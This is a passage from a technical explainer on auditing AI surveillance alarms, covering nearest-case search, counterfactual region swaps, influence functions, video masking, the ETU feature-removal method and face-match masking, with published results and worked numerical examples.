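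| Canteen, foil sweet bag | 0.74 | (2, 6, 1) | 5.66 | (2, 5, 5) | 1.41 |

The whole-frame search returns two images of the same car park, one with an alarm and one without. The object search returns the two shiny bags. Masking showed that the alarm didn't depend on the rest of the scene, so other images of the car park do little to explain it.

The hand alone was also enough to keep the alarm on, but a search on the packet's embedding wouldn't reveal that. The investigator should therefore run a separate search for the hand.

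One way to get an object embedding is to cut out the object, enlarge it and run the crop through the classifier, but the enlarged crop may be unlike the images the classifier was trained on. The other is to run the whole frame and keep only the internal values at the object's position. This avoids the unusual input, but in later layers those values also contain information about the surroundings. With either method, the embedding should come from the classifier that raised the alarm, because a general image-search tool would find frames that a different network represents similarly.

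### Explaining an anomaly by the nearest normal case

Some surveillance systems use an *anomaly detector*, which has no class such as "gun" but builds a model of normal activity from ordinary footage and raises an alarm when something departs far enough from it. Comparison with normal cases can be part of how these systems decide to raise an alarm.

Szymanowicz, Charles and Cipolla (2021), in *X-MAN*, describe each pair of a person and an object with 112 numbers: 29 for possible interactions, 81 for object classes and two for the size of the box around the person. They compress these numbers and fit a mixture of two to seven bell-shaped clusters to the normal footage. A frame is anomalous if any pair in it has a low enough probability under the mixture. The explanation compares the pair with the centre μ of the closest cluster, using

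(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the compressed description of the pair and Σ records how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. Rewriting this sum in terms of the original 112 numbers shows which of them contributed most. In one example, the anomaly is "holding a bicycle", the closest normal event is "holding a bag", and the bicycle accounts for most of the difference. The "normal event" here is the average of a cluster, so there may be no clip that an investigator could watch.

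X-MAN is also the name of their dataset, which labels the reasons for anomalies in 22,722 frames from three public collections. Of its 40,618 labels, 22,640 name an action, 14,828 an object and 3,150 a location. These labels made it possible to score explanations as well as detections. On the classes that their networks could recognise, mean average precision (100 percent is perfect) was 42.1 percent on UCSD Ped2, 17.2 percent on Avenue and 11.7 percent on ShanghaiTech. Without the interaction numbers, it fell to 21.2, 15.4 and 7.6 percent. Interactions helped on all three collections, but the stated reasons were still often wrong on Avenue and ShanghaiTech.

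The detector was less accurate than the best alternatives. It scored 84.4 percent on Ped2, where the leader scored 97.0 and chance is 50. *Attribute-based Representations for Accurate and Interpretable Video Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2022) later reached 99.1 percent on Ped2 by describing each object by its speed, its pose and a deep representation. People can't read the deep representation, so the result doesn't prove that a fully readable detector can be that accurate.

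Singh, Jones and Learned-Miller (2023), in *EVAL*, compare new video with stored cases instead of averages. Their system divides the view into overlapping squares about as tall as a person and cuts the video into clips of ten frames. For each clip, networks produce 128 numbers each for appearance, direction of motion, speed and the share of still pixels. The system keeps a separate set of normal clips, called *exemplars*, for every square. It stores a new clip only if the clip is farther than a set distance from all those already stored. The distance between two clips is

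d = d_app/Z_app + d_ang/Z_ang + d_mag/Z_mag + d_bkg/Z_bkg,

where each Z scales its term to a maximum of about 1. The anomaly score of a test clip is its distance to the nearest exemplar in the same square, and Singh and colleagues suggest an alarm threshold of 1.8.

In one street video, a person jaywalks across a lane where cars normally drive down and to the right. The nearest exemplar, at a distance of 2.08, is an unidentified object moving fast in the same direction as the cars. The explanation is that a person is walking where cars drive, in an unusual direction. In another video, a running man scores 1.81, barely enough for an alarm. The network fails to recognise him as a person, but the explanation is still right because the nearest exemplar differs mainly in speed.

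The next table compares EVAL with the best earlier result that Singh and colleagues list for each collection. The region score measures how well a method finds the anomalous parts of individual frames, and the track score measures how well it follows an anomaly through the video. Both scores allow up to one false detection per frame. A perfect score is 100.

| Collection | Typical anomalies | Region score, EVAL | Region score, best earlier | Track score, EVAL | Track score, best earlier |
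|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avenue | Running, throwing objects | 68.2 | 66.0 | 87.6 | 89.3 |
| ShanghaiTech | Fighting, chasing, cycling among pedestrians | 59.2 | 45.5 | 89.4 | 84.5 |
| Street Scene | Jaywalking, loitering, leaving a lane | 24.3 | 21.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 |

These scores concern detection. Singh and colleagues illustrate the explanations with examples but don't measure how often they are right.

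They also tried dropping parts of the distance, which directly tests what should count as similar. On Street Scene, appearance alone had a region score of 1.1 and direction of motion alone had 24.5. On Avenue, appearance alone scored 75.6, better than the full distance. They conclude that combining everything works best across the benchmarks, but the two results for appearance alone suggest that the best measure depends on the scene. *Learning a distance function with a Siamese network to localize anomalies* (2020) instead trains a network to measure the distance between a new clip and the exemplars.

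EVAL's fixed squares have a drawback similar to that of whole-frame search. According to *ComplexVAD* (2025), they mark anomalies less precisely and raise more false alarms than a method based on detected objects. In *Tracklet-based Explainable Video Anomaly Localization*, Singh, Jones and Learned-Miller (2024) switched from squares to objects, comparing each object's short trajectory, appearance, size and location with those of normal objects.

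All of this assumes footage from the same camera. In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) note that a fight is normal inside a boxing ring and anomalous in the audience. They reviewed 46 papers on anomaly detection from five major conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found none that modelled where in the view an activity is normal. Three general-purpose methods that scored 0.80 to 0.85 on a collection of crime videos scored 0.49 to 0.56 on Street Scene, where 0.5 is chance. Two methods that learned the scene first scored 0.67. Street Scene covers only one street, and Jones also co-wrote EVAL, but the result fits the boxing example. For a gun detector, footage from other cameras is also useful because the same classifier runs on all of them. A foil bag in another school is still evidence of how that classifier represents foil bags, though frames from the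 same camera make it easier to rule out differences in angle and image quality.

### Exchanging regions with a frame that raised no alarm

The canteen sweet bag scored 0.74 and the crisp packet 0.91. The two frames differ in many ways, so comparing them by eye won't establish which difference mattered. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest exchange of regions between two images that changes the classifier's decision.

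Their method splits the network into two parts. The first turns an image into a grid of cells, each with its own list of numbers, and the second computes the class from the grid. Call the grids φ(x) for the image under study and φ(z) for an image that the network puts in another class. The edited grid is

φ* = (1 − a) ∘ φ(x) + a ∘ Pφ(z).

Here, the values in a are 1 for each cell to replace and 0 for each cell to keep, and ∘ applies them cell by cell. P rearranges the cells of the second image, so that a beak at its top left can replace a beak in the middle of the first image. The aim is to replace as few cells as possible while making the network choose the second image's class. For an alarm, the aim would be to bring the score below t.

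Testing every combination would take far too long, so Goyal and colleagues search greedily:

1. Try replacing each cell of the first image with each cell of the second.
2. Keep the exchange that raises the probability of the second class most.
3. Stop if the decision has changed. Otherwise, repeat with the remaining cells.

On a 7 by 7 grid, the first round has 49 × 49 = 2,401 exchanges to test. As with the greedy search for a reversing set, the result may not be the smallest possible. A faster version uses gradients to choose each exchange, and it picked the same one as the full search about 80 percent of the time.

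For photographs of 200 bird species, changing the decision took an average of 7.4 exchanges when the second species was random and 5.3 when it was similar to the first. This is a good reason to use the nearest frame without an alarm instead of an arbitrary one. The best first exchange fell in the same place 78 percent of the time when the second image changed but its species didn't, and 42 percent of the time when the species changed. So the region that explains why the detector reported a gun rather than a phone may differ from the one that explains why it reported a gun rather than an umbrella.

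Of the regions selected for exchange, 97 percent were inside the birds' outlines, but the paired regions showed the same body part only 20 percent of the time. In one case, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) therefore require both regions to contain the same part, and they draw replacements from several other images at once. They report explanations that are 27 percent more consistent in matching parts and about ten times faster to compute. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) continues this approach with five other images.

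Goyal and colleagues exchange cells inside the network and use composite pictures only to illustrate the result. An investigator without access to the network's internal values can do something similar by pasting pixels from one image into another and rerunning the detector. Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, object that exchanging regions requires a close match in scale, viewpoint and lighting. This objection applies to pasted pixels, since a bag copied from canteen footage into a car park image would keep the canteen's lighting. However, they wrongly describe Goyal's method as working on pixels.

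Suppose she corrects the brightness and pastes the sweet bag over the crisp packet. In this invented case, the score is 0.86 and the alarm stays on. When she also pastes in the other student's hand, the score falls to 0.75 and the alarm stops. The smallest exchange that stops the alarm covers both regions, which agrees with the masking results. The edited frame still shows a hand holding a shiny bag, so the alarm must have depended on something more specific, perhaps the grip or the packet's shape.

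### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether these exchanges could teach people. They recruited 26 graduate students in machine learning because the task was hard. In each session, a student learned to distinguish two bird species from nine training pictures and then classified five test pictures from memory. After a wrong answer in training, one group saw the regions to exchange between the two species. A second group saw a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the region most important to the predicted class. A third group found out only that the answer was wrong.

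Test scores were 78.8 percent with exchanged regions, 74.3 percent with heat maps and 71.1 percent with no explanation. The advantage of exchanged regions was significant only at the 87 percent confidence level over no explanation and at 51 percent over heat maps. Researchers usually require 95 percent, so the experiment doesn't establish either advantage. In a smaller study, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4 percent with exchanged regions and 61.7 percent without them. These results are encouraging, but learning to identify a bird is a different task from judging whether an alarm is false (a later section covers people who review alarms).

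### Resemblance and influence

If a search returns a foil bag from last spring, that footage usually can't have caused the detector's mistake, because the classifier never trained on it. The match shows how the classifier groups images, a grouping that comes from its developers' training pictures. Past footage does affect the detector when a vendor retrains on its customers' footage, or in systems such as EVAL, where the stored cases are part of the model. Adding the jaywalker's clip to EVAL's exemplars would reduce the clip's distance to zero and stop the alarm.

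Developers could test whether one training picture affected the alarm by removing that picture, retraining the classifier and running it on the alarm frame again. Doing this for every picture would take far too much computing. *Influence functions*, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

Training chooses the weights θ* that minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ) over n pictures, where the loss ℓ measures the error on each. Giving one picture z a small extra weight ε moves the best weights to approximately

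θ* − ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the picture's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply it curves. The effect on the loss for a new image x, per unit of extra weight, is therefore

I(z, x) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Removing a picture means setting ε to −1/n, so the loss on x changes by about −I(z, x)/n. One sentence in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) omits this minus sign, which would make helpful pictures look harmful. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) includes the minus sign.

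A model with one weight, θ, shows how the estimate works. Its loss for a training value z is ½(θ − z)², so H is 1. If 100 training values have a mean of 2, then θ* = 2. One of the values is 12, and its gradient is 2 − 12 = −10. The formula predicts that removing it will lower θ by 0.1, to 1.900. Retraining on the other 99 values gives 188/99, or 1.899.

The estimate is this good because the loss has a single lowest point and curves evenly around it. The loss of a deep network doesn't have this shape. Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with actual retraining, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when both give the same order. For a tiny network trained on flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97, but it fell to 0.51 when they trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Widening a small network from 8 to 50 units lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56, and it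 was also lower for deeper networks. On ImageNet, the retraining results were themselves too noisy to be a reliable check on the estimates.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argues that influence estimates can be accurate in neural networks, but not as predictions of how retraining without a picture would change the network. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) concludes that they predict the effect of briefly continuing to train the finished network on a slightly changed loss. Neither result would let an investigator say that the alarm would not have happened without a particular training picture.

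Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show exactly when similarity does equal influence. Freeze the embedding φ, let the output be w·φ(x), and take one small step of size η that raises the output for a training picture z. The step changes w by ηφ(z), so the output for x changes by

η φ(x)·φ(z),

which is the similarity of the two embeddings times a constant. But this step ignores the picture's label and how the network actually trained. Li and colleagues also found that rankings of influential pictures can differ substantially depending on whether one measures the loss or the logit, even with exact calculations. A vendor that names the most influential training pictures should therefore say which output it measured and what change to the training it imagined.

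### Training-data attribution in 2025 and 2026

The most accurate recent method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a slight change in each picture's weight would affect a given output. It uses those derivatives to predict the effect of removing pictures altogether. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by retraining a small image classifier after removing random sets of 1 percent of the training pictures. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods.

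This is a large improvement, but the method only predicts how one particular network would have turned out, with the same starting weights and the same order of pictures. It also requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the data have predictable effects, and many standard procedures have to be modified first. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the validity of the results depends on the training recipe. Predicting the effect of removing random pictures is also easier than predicting the effect of removing the ones an investigator cares about, such as every picture of a pistol held at hip height.

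The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the entire training run for each prediction, and it looks for ways to share that work across many predictions. One pass might be practical for a single serious alarm, but not for every alert in a school district.

Methods that approximate the training path with less computation vary widely in accuracy. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing methods assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers now normally use. They corrected this and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. For one small image network, the correlation was 0.09 at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001 and 0.79 at 0.00001. An investigator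 can't tell from a list of influential pictures whether the estimates behind it are accurate.

All these methods require the training pictures and detailed records of the training run, so in practice only the vendor can use them. If someone already suspects certain training pictures, the vendor can get a result that is easier to interpret by retraining the model several times with those pictures and several times without them, then comparing how often the alarm frame reaches the threshold.

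### Gaps in the archive and the cost of keeping footage

A nearest-case search always returns something, even if the archive contains nothing similar. The investigator should compare the distances from the alarm frame to its matches with the distances between ordinary frames and their own nearest neighbours. If most ordinary frames have a neighbour within a distance of 2 and the alarm's closest match is at 9, the investigator should report that the archive has no similar case.

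The outcomes of similar past alarms also need to be compared with those of past alarms in general. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1 percent of the alerts forwarded to the district required police notification. If ten of those alerts were picked at random, there would be at least a 90 percent chance that none had required it (0.99¹⁰ is 0.904). Finding ten similar past alarms that were harmless is therefore weak evidence that the new one is harmless. Usually nobody has checked the frames that scored below the alarm threshold, so some could show real guns that the detector missed.

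Frames without an alarm are also the ones a system is most likely to delete, and there are many of them. One frame per second from 7,000 cameras comes to about 605 million frames a day. Their embeddings alone, at 2,048 four-byte numbers each, would take up about 5 terabytes a day. EVAL's rule for storing only new kinds of clip would reduce this considerably. On UCSD Ped2, a stricter rule cut the number of exemplars from 45,795 to 4,470 with no loss of accuracy. But thinning the archive also removes the record of how often something happened, so the system should count the clips each exemplar stands for. Singh and colleagues add that the first footage from a scene can't cover every normal change, and the archive will need new cases over time.

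Most people in such an archive have done nothing to attract attention, and in a school most of them are children. Keeping their footage for months to explain an occasional alarm reduces the privacy of all of them. The search also exposes the images to more people, because an explanation for one student may include pictures of others. Omnilert cited its privacy policy when it declined to release a single frame from Kenwood, and a list of similar cases would raise the same issue for each image. With suitable embeddings, an index that finds similar bags could also find the same person on every camera.

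A district can reduce these risks by keeping crops of objects without faces, deleting most frames after a short period and restricting who can run a search. Each measure removes something the investigator might need. An investigator can't search for similar postures with object crops, or exchange pixels between images with only stored embeddings. The embeddings also become useless when the vendor updates the network, unless someone has kept the frames to compute new ones. *Traceprop* (2026) notes that Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs. These logs could preserve scores and times, but they wouldn't support any of these searches without the frames.

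Staged footage can fill some of the gaps. Adult volunteers can stand in front of the same camera with crisp packets, phones and umbrellas, holding each in several ways and in different light. The investigator then has similar cases in which she knows what each person was holding, including many that raise no alarm, and she doesn't have to keep a record of everyone who walked past. Only real footage can show how often students carry foil bags past the camera without setting off the detector.

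## Alarms from video and from face matching

Masking one frame is enough when a detector scores frames separately. Some systems score a whole clip, so the investigator has to choose which frames to mask as well as which region. Face-recognition systems score a pair of pictures, and the result depends on which picture she masks.

### Masking in time

A system that scores single frames may still wait for several high scores in a row before it raises an alarm. Suppose it needs three consecutive frames at or above 0.80, and six frames score 0.78, 0.95, 0.86, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.79. Frames 2 to 5 set off the alarm. Covering the object in frame 2, which has the highest score, leaves frames 3 to 5 as a run of three, so the alarm stays on. Covering it in frame 4 leaves no run longer than two, so the alarm stops.

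A clip classifier returns one score f(x) for the whole run of frames x = (x₁, …, x_T), so no frame has a score of its own. Four regions in each of 16 frames make 64 pieces to mask, and there are 635,376 ways to choose four of them. Neighbouring frames also look nearly the same, so if the investigator covers the object in one frame, the other 15 still show it and the alarm will often stay on. Covering the object throughout the clip first is easier. If that stops the alarm, she can uncover a few frames at a time to find out when the object mattered.

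The mask has to follow the object. A hand that moves 10 pixels per frame travels 150 pixels in 16 frames, so it would soon leave a fixed 60-pixel patch, and a patch large enough to cover the whole path would hide much besides the hand. Tracking software can move the mask from frame to frame, but she should check every position by eye. If the camera is fixed, she can fill each masked area with the same area from the empty frame.

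### Masks that look like motion

A mask that covers a region in frame 5 but not in frame 6, or that shifts a few pixels between frames, adds motion to the video. A classifier that responds to motion may respond to the mask itself, so a change in the score is weak evidence about the object underneath.

Some anomaly detectors are especially vulnerable to this. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design that predicts each frame from the preceding ones and treats a large prediction error as a sign of an anomaly. A mask that suddenly appears is hard to predict, so it could raise the score.

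*Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020) reduces flicker by penalising masks that change abruptly in space or time. An investigator drawing masks by hand can keep the mask on for the whole clip and smooth its path. The investigator can also run a sham edit by moving the same mask along the same path over bare wall. If the score changes noticeably, the detector is responding to the mask's movement.

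Other tests change the frames themselves. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) defines seven of them for video object detectors, including hiding the start of a clip, hiding every second frame and shuffling the order. One version of the shuffle leaves the last frame in place. If accuracy stays high, the detector relies mainly on that frame. When every second frame is replaced with the dataset's average picture, the clip flashes between footage and a blur of colour. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the flashing itself may lower accuracy.

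### Separating where from when

A classifier might recognise "put down plate" from the plate or from the downward movement, and an ordinary heat map doesn't distinguish the two. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, therefore fit two masks at once. One marks the pixels to keep in each frame and blurs the rest. The other marks the frames to keep. In place of each remaining frame, the method puts a copy of the nearest kept frame:

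x̂ᵢ = x′ᵢ if the method keeps frame i, and x′ⱼ if it doesn't,

where x′ is the clip after blurring and j is the kept frame nearest to i.

Vasu and colleagues chose copied frames, which look normal and stop the movement, because the alternatives add misleading evidence. Blank or average frames look unlike the training footage, shuffled frames create movements that never happened, and blended frames leave ghost images.

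They say the movement falls to exactly zero, but this is true only within each block of copies. Suppose a clip has eight frames and the method keeps frames 2 and 7. Frames 1 to 4 then all show frame 2, frames 5 to 8 all show frame 7, and the object jumps between frames 4 and 5. For an alarm, replacing the whole clip with copies of one frame is a safer first test. If the alarm stays on, it didn't depend on movement. If it stops, she should repeat the test with a few other frames, since the first may have shown the object poorly.

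On three collections of action videos, the method's masks were about five times sparser than those of the strongest competitor. Removing the content they marked also lowered the classifier's confidence fastest in most comparisons. The classifiers for two of the collections have separate outputs for nouns and verbs. The noun output is meant to shape the pixel mask and the verb output the frame mask, but the wrong output influenced each mask about as much as the right one did (median ratios of 0.85 and 1.23).

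An alarm usually has only one score. For classifiers that output a single score, Vasu and colleagues steer the frame mask towards frames with a lot of visible movement. The mask then partly reflects the assumption that movement matters, but an investigator of "hand movement" at Kenwood would want to test that assumption. The method also needs the classifier's gradients.

### Generating a different course of events

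Early counterfactual methods for video selected evidence from the existing footage, while recent ones generate a new clip. *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (2018), an early example, pointed to regions of the clip and named their attributes to explain why a classifier chose "pole vault" over "long jump".

*Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model that turns a starting picture and random noise into a video. The method first adjusts the noise until the generated video resembles the original, then adjusts it further until the classifier outputs the target label, with a penalty for changing the video's visual style. In one example, a classifier labelled a face "angry" with 98 percent confidence, and the generated clip shows the facial movements that changed the label to "sad".

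They also built a test set of shapes moving up, down, left or right, in which no single frame reveals the direction. Their classifier got all of these clips right. It scored 98.9 percent on emotions but only 54.2 percent on 60 human actions, which means many of the action counterfactuals may explain wrong predictions.

The generated clip always begins with the original first frame. If a crisp packet is already visible there, the method can change what the student does with the packet but can't remove it from that frame. The method is therefore better suited to questions about movement than to questions about the object.

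*LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to a compressed version of the original clip, then removes it while following the classifier's gradient. Varshney and colleagues tested the method on facial expressions, actions and heart ultrasound. The ultrasound model estimates ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The target was 35 for hearts with an estimate of at least 50, and 60 for the others. In one example with a target of 35, an older method that doesn't use the model's feedback reached 42.7, while Varshney and colleagues report that theirs came close to the target. But 42.7 is below 50, so the older method's clip would also be a valid counterfactual if the estimate only had to cross that boundary.

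To remove accidental changes, they generate a second clip from the same noise without the classifier's guidance. Where the guided and unguided clips differ enough, they keep the guided pixels, and everywhere else they restore the original:

refined clip = (1 − M) × original + M × guided clip.

The formula computes M separately for each pixel in each frame and does nothing to keep it steady over time. The refined clip could therefore flicker, so the investigator should run the classifier on it again before using it as an explanation.

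The method also puts the target answer into a text prompt for the generator. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier image method for doing this, because the edit then reflects what the generator learned about the word as well as what the classifier responds to. The same objection applies here, since a clip edited towards "sad" may contain signs of sadness that the classifier does not use.

### ETU: removing events from a video's features

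Many anomaly detectors for CCTV never receive pixels. A general-purpose network first converts each short piece of video into a list of numbers, called *features*, and the detector scores those. An investigator can mask the pixels and compute new features, but she can also change the features directly. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, do this with a method called ETU (Explain The Unexplainable):

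1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about video in text, lists the agents in each training video, their actions and the visible outcomes. It links them into chains, such as a person who hits a window, leaving it broken.
2. A second network learns to predict these chains from the video's features and compresses them into 512 numbers.
3. A diffusion model learns to restore noisy features with the help of those 512 numbers.
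4. For a test video, ETU adds noise to the features and restores them twice, once with all the chains and once with some of them removed. The unchanged detector then scores both versions.

The result for a removal m is

Δ = Φ(all chains) − Φ(m removed),

where Φ measures how well the detector separates anomalous frames from normal ones across the whole test set. In the main experiment, Φ is the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. If Δ is 5 points, the removal put about five more of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

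The main comparison used real CCTV footage from the UCF-Crime dataset and features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev removed every chain that led to an outcome. As a control, they removed the same number of nodes (agents, actions or outcomes) at random.

| Detector | AUC points lost, outcome chains removed | AUC points lost, random nodes removed | Difference (95% interval) |
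|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 6.78 | −1.45 | 8.23 (4.89 to 21.36) |
| UR-DMU | 5.21 | −0.68 | 5.89 (3.98 to 15.27) |
| RTFM | 6.77 | 0.86 | 5.91 (2.93 to 18.67) |
| DSANet | 4.23 | −1.22 | 5.45 (3.22 to 14.21) |
| VadCLIP | 6.47 | 1.13 | 5.34 (0.47 to 22.76) |
| GlanceVAD | 5.09 | 0.37 | 4.72 (4.45 to 19.23) |

A negative loss means the detector improved. Removing the chains caused a larger loss in all six detectors than the random removals did, but the intervals are wide, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

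Restoring the features with all the chains in place led to a loss of at most 0.30 points, so the restoration didn't cause the losses. The amount of change doesn't explain them either, because random removals moved the features farther than removing the chains did in the median video. On anomalous videos alone, removing the chains moved the features slightly farther, but the detectors' responses differed much more, with an average loss of 10.46 points from removing the chains and a gain of 0.43 from random removals.

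Replacing the content with unrelated content had a larger effect on most detectors, with losses from 4.03 to 37.52 points, so the detectors probably depend on much more of the scene than its outcome chains.

### How a generator can manufacture the effect

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tried training the diffusion model to make the version without the chains clearly different from the full version, and found that this ruins the audit. The diffusion model can meet this requirement by producing features unlike those of any real video. The detector's score then changes because the features are strange, and the audit would wrongly attribute the change to the missing events.

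With this generator, removing one random node lowered the detectors' scores by 9.91 points on average, compared with 15.18 for removing all the outcome chains. RTFM's score fell by 42.48 points when the matched number of random nodes was removed, but rose by 0.46 when the chains were removed. Only one of the six detectors was clearly more sensitive to removing the chains, and two were clearly more sensitive to the random removals. The main version of ETU avoids this by training the diffusion model only to reconstruct features with all the chains present.

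ETU still has a trained preference in the network that compresses the chains. That network is trained to change its 512 numbers sharply when outcome chains are removed and hardly at all when background nodes are. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev dropped that training objective, removing the chains lowered performance by 0.23 to 2.22 points and random removals lowered it by 0.30 to 1.00, with no reliable difference for any detector. They acknowledge that removing background nodes has a near-zero effect because of this training, so the result isn't evidence that detectors ignore the background.

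The random removals are still good evidence that the detectors respond to a particular kind of change in the features, rather than to any change of that size. It is less certain that this change corresponds to the events themselves. Three vision-language models agreed fairly well on what was in a video but poorly on how those things were linked. On a scale where 1 means identical links, two models describing the same video scored 0.14 to 0.25, while descriptions of different videos of the same type of crime scored 0.11 to 0.17. The "chain of events" therefore depends heavily on which model wrote it. ETU also removes every outcome chain in a video, including ordinary ones, so the result can't be attributed to the crime alone.

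Even a perfect version of this audit would describe a detector's behavior across a dataset rather than explain a single alarm. AUC depends only on how the frames rank, so a removal that halved every score could cancel every alarm without changing the AUC. The results also vary between the individual videos that D'Amicantonio and Bondarev show. They removed the node "man" from two scenes of the same film and measured another detector's average precision, a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.872 to 0.865 in one scene and from 0.537 to 0.399 in the other. To explain a particular alarm, an investigator would need to know whether that clip's score fell below the threshold, and masking the clip itself would give her clearer evidence.

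### Captions that don't track the score

Some surveillance systems use a vision-language model to write a sentence about each alarm. The sentence is easy to read but may have no connection to the anomaly score. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tested this on three clips with Holmes-VAU, which produces a score and a written explanation. They asked for an explanation twice, the second time telling the model to leave out something in the scene.

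In a robbery clip, a prompt to ignore one person changed the model's explanation but barely changed the scores, and the new explanation still mentioned that person. In an earthquake clip, the model first reported a car accident, then described a normal street when told to suppose there was no earthquake. The score stayed below 0.2 throughout with both prompts, so it never reflected the reported accident. In a storm clip, the model named a tornado both times, even after the prompt excluded the wind, and the scores again barely changed.

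Three clips are too few to show how common this is. A steady score is also reasonable, because only the question changed, not the video. But the examples show that the explanation can change while the score stays the same, so the score can't simply follow from the explanation. Some systems do connect the two, such as VERA, which D'Amicantonio and Bondarev mention and whose score depends on learned questions about the video.

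Other designs separate detection from description completely. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (Asres, Jiao and Omlin, 2026) presents a CCTV system in which a small detector scores the footage and a vision-language model describes it only after an alarm. This saves computing and keeps the language model's biases out of the detection. It also means the description can't have contributed to the alarm, so the model might correctly describe a man running with a bag when the detector was responding to a flickering lamp.

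An investigator can use such a caption to help decide what to mask. If it mentions a bag, she can cover the bag throughout the clip and rerun the detector. In Asres and colleagues' system, she would have to mask the anonymised footage, because the software covers people's whole bodies before the footage reaches the detector. If done carelessly, this anonymisation can also hide a weapon that overlaps the body, a problem Asres and colleagues try to reduce.

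### Which picture to mask in a face match

A face-recognition system converts each face into an embedding. It compares the face from the camera, called the *probe*, with the stored pictures of people on a watchlist. A common score is the cosine similarity

s(p, g) = φ(p)·φ(g) / (|φ(p)| |φ(g)|),

where p is the probe and g is a stored picture. The system raises an alarm if s(p, g) ≥ t. The probe has no score on its own, so a heat map of one face explains nothing unless it names the other.

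Suppose a probe and a stored picture have a similarity of 0.62, the alarm threshold is 0.55, and both faces wear dark glasses. Covering the glasses in the probe lowers the score to 0.48 and cancels the alarm. Covering them in the stored picture instead lowers it only to 0.58. Covering them in both might raise it to 0.64, because the pictures now share the same grey band. The investigator should run all three tests and report which pictures she masked in each. She can also replace the stored picture with another of the same person. If the score falls to 0.41, the match depended on something particular to the original stored picture, such as its lighting or the glasses.

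With a live camera, the system checks the same person in many frames. A person in view for 30 frames, compared with 500 stored pictures, produces 15,000 scores, and one score at the threshold may be enough for an alarm. If an investigator masks only the frame with the highest score, the frame with the next highest score may still trigger the alarm.

### Why this person and not another

Masking the probe can show why the match reached the threshold and why the system matched person A instead of person B, two questions that are easy to mix up. In this invented example, the threshold is again 0.55.

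| Region masked in the probe | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | A's lead | Alarm for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | On |
| Eyes and nose | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 | Off |
| Eyebrows | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.04 | On |

The alarm depended on the eyes and nose, but these supported the matches to A and B about equally. The eyebrows favoured A over B the most, though masking them didn't stop the alarm. If B had been a different person, another region might have distinguished the two.

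Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, concentrate on the comparison between people. Explanations of a single pair nearly always highlight the area around the eyes and nose, which they find unhelpful for finer distinctions. They use three pictures: the probe, a *mate* (another picture of the same person) and a *nonmate* (a picture of someone else). Their measure is the triplet loss

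L = max(0, |p − m|² − |p − n|² + α),

where p, m and n are the embeddings of the probe, mate and nonmate, and α is a margin. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. With A as the mate, B as the nonmate and α = 0.3, the loss in the example is 0.76 − 1.00 + 0.3 = 0.06. Masking the eyes and nose raises it only to 0.08, while masking the eyebrows raises it to 0.22.

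Their masking method, DISE, is a version of RISE that uses this loss. It hides two small patches of the probe at a time, mostly in areas that seem important based on the network's internal values. Masks that move the probe away from the mate and towards the nonmate get the most weight in the final map. In their tests, blurred patches worked better than grey ones.

*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) objects that a real system compares each pair's similarity score with a threshold, independently of any third picture, so the explanation should have a separate map for each pair. This is right for a watchlist alarm that depends only on a threshold, but the three-picture version is more useful when the system returns a ranked list and someone asks why A came first.

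### The inpainting game

Williford and colleagues tested such explanations on pictures where they knew which facial feature should be highlighted. They used an inpainter to change one feature, such as the nose, eyebrows or mouth, in a picture of the mate, and kept changes that lowered the match score for the network under test. The edited picture served as the nonmate. Since it was identical to the mate outside the edited feature, only that feature could explain why the network scored the two pictures differently. An explanation did well if it highlighted that part of the probe and little else.

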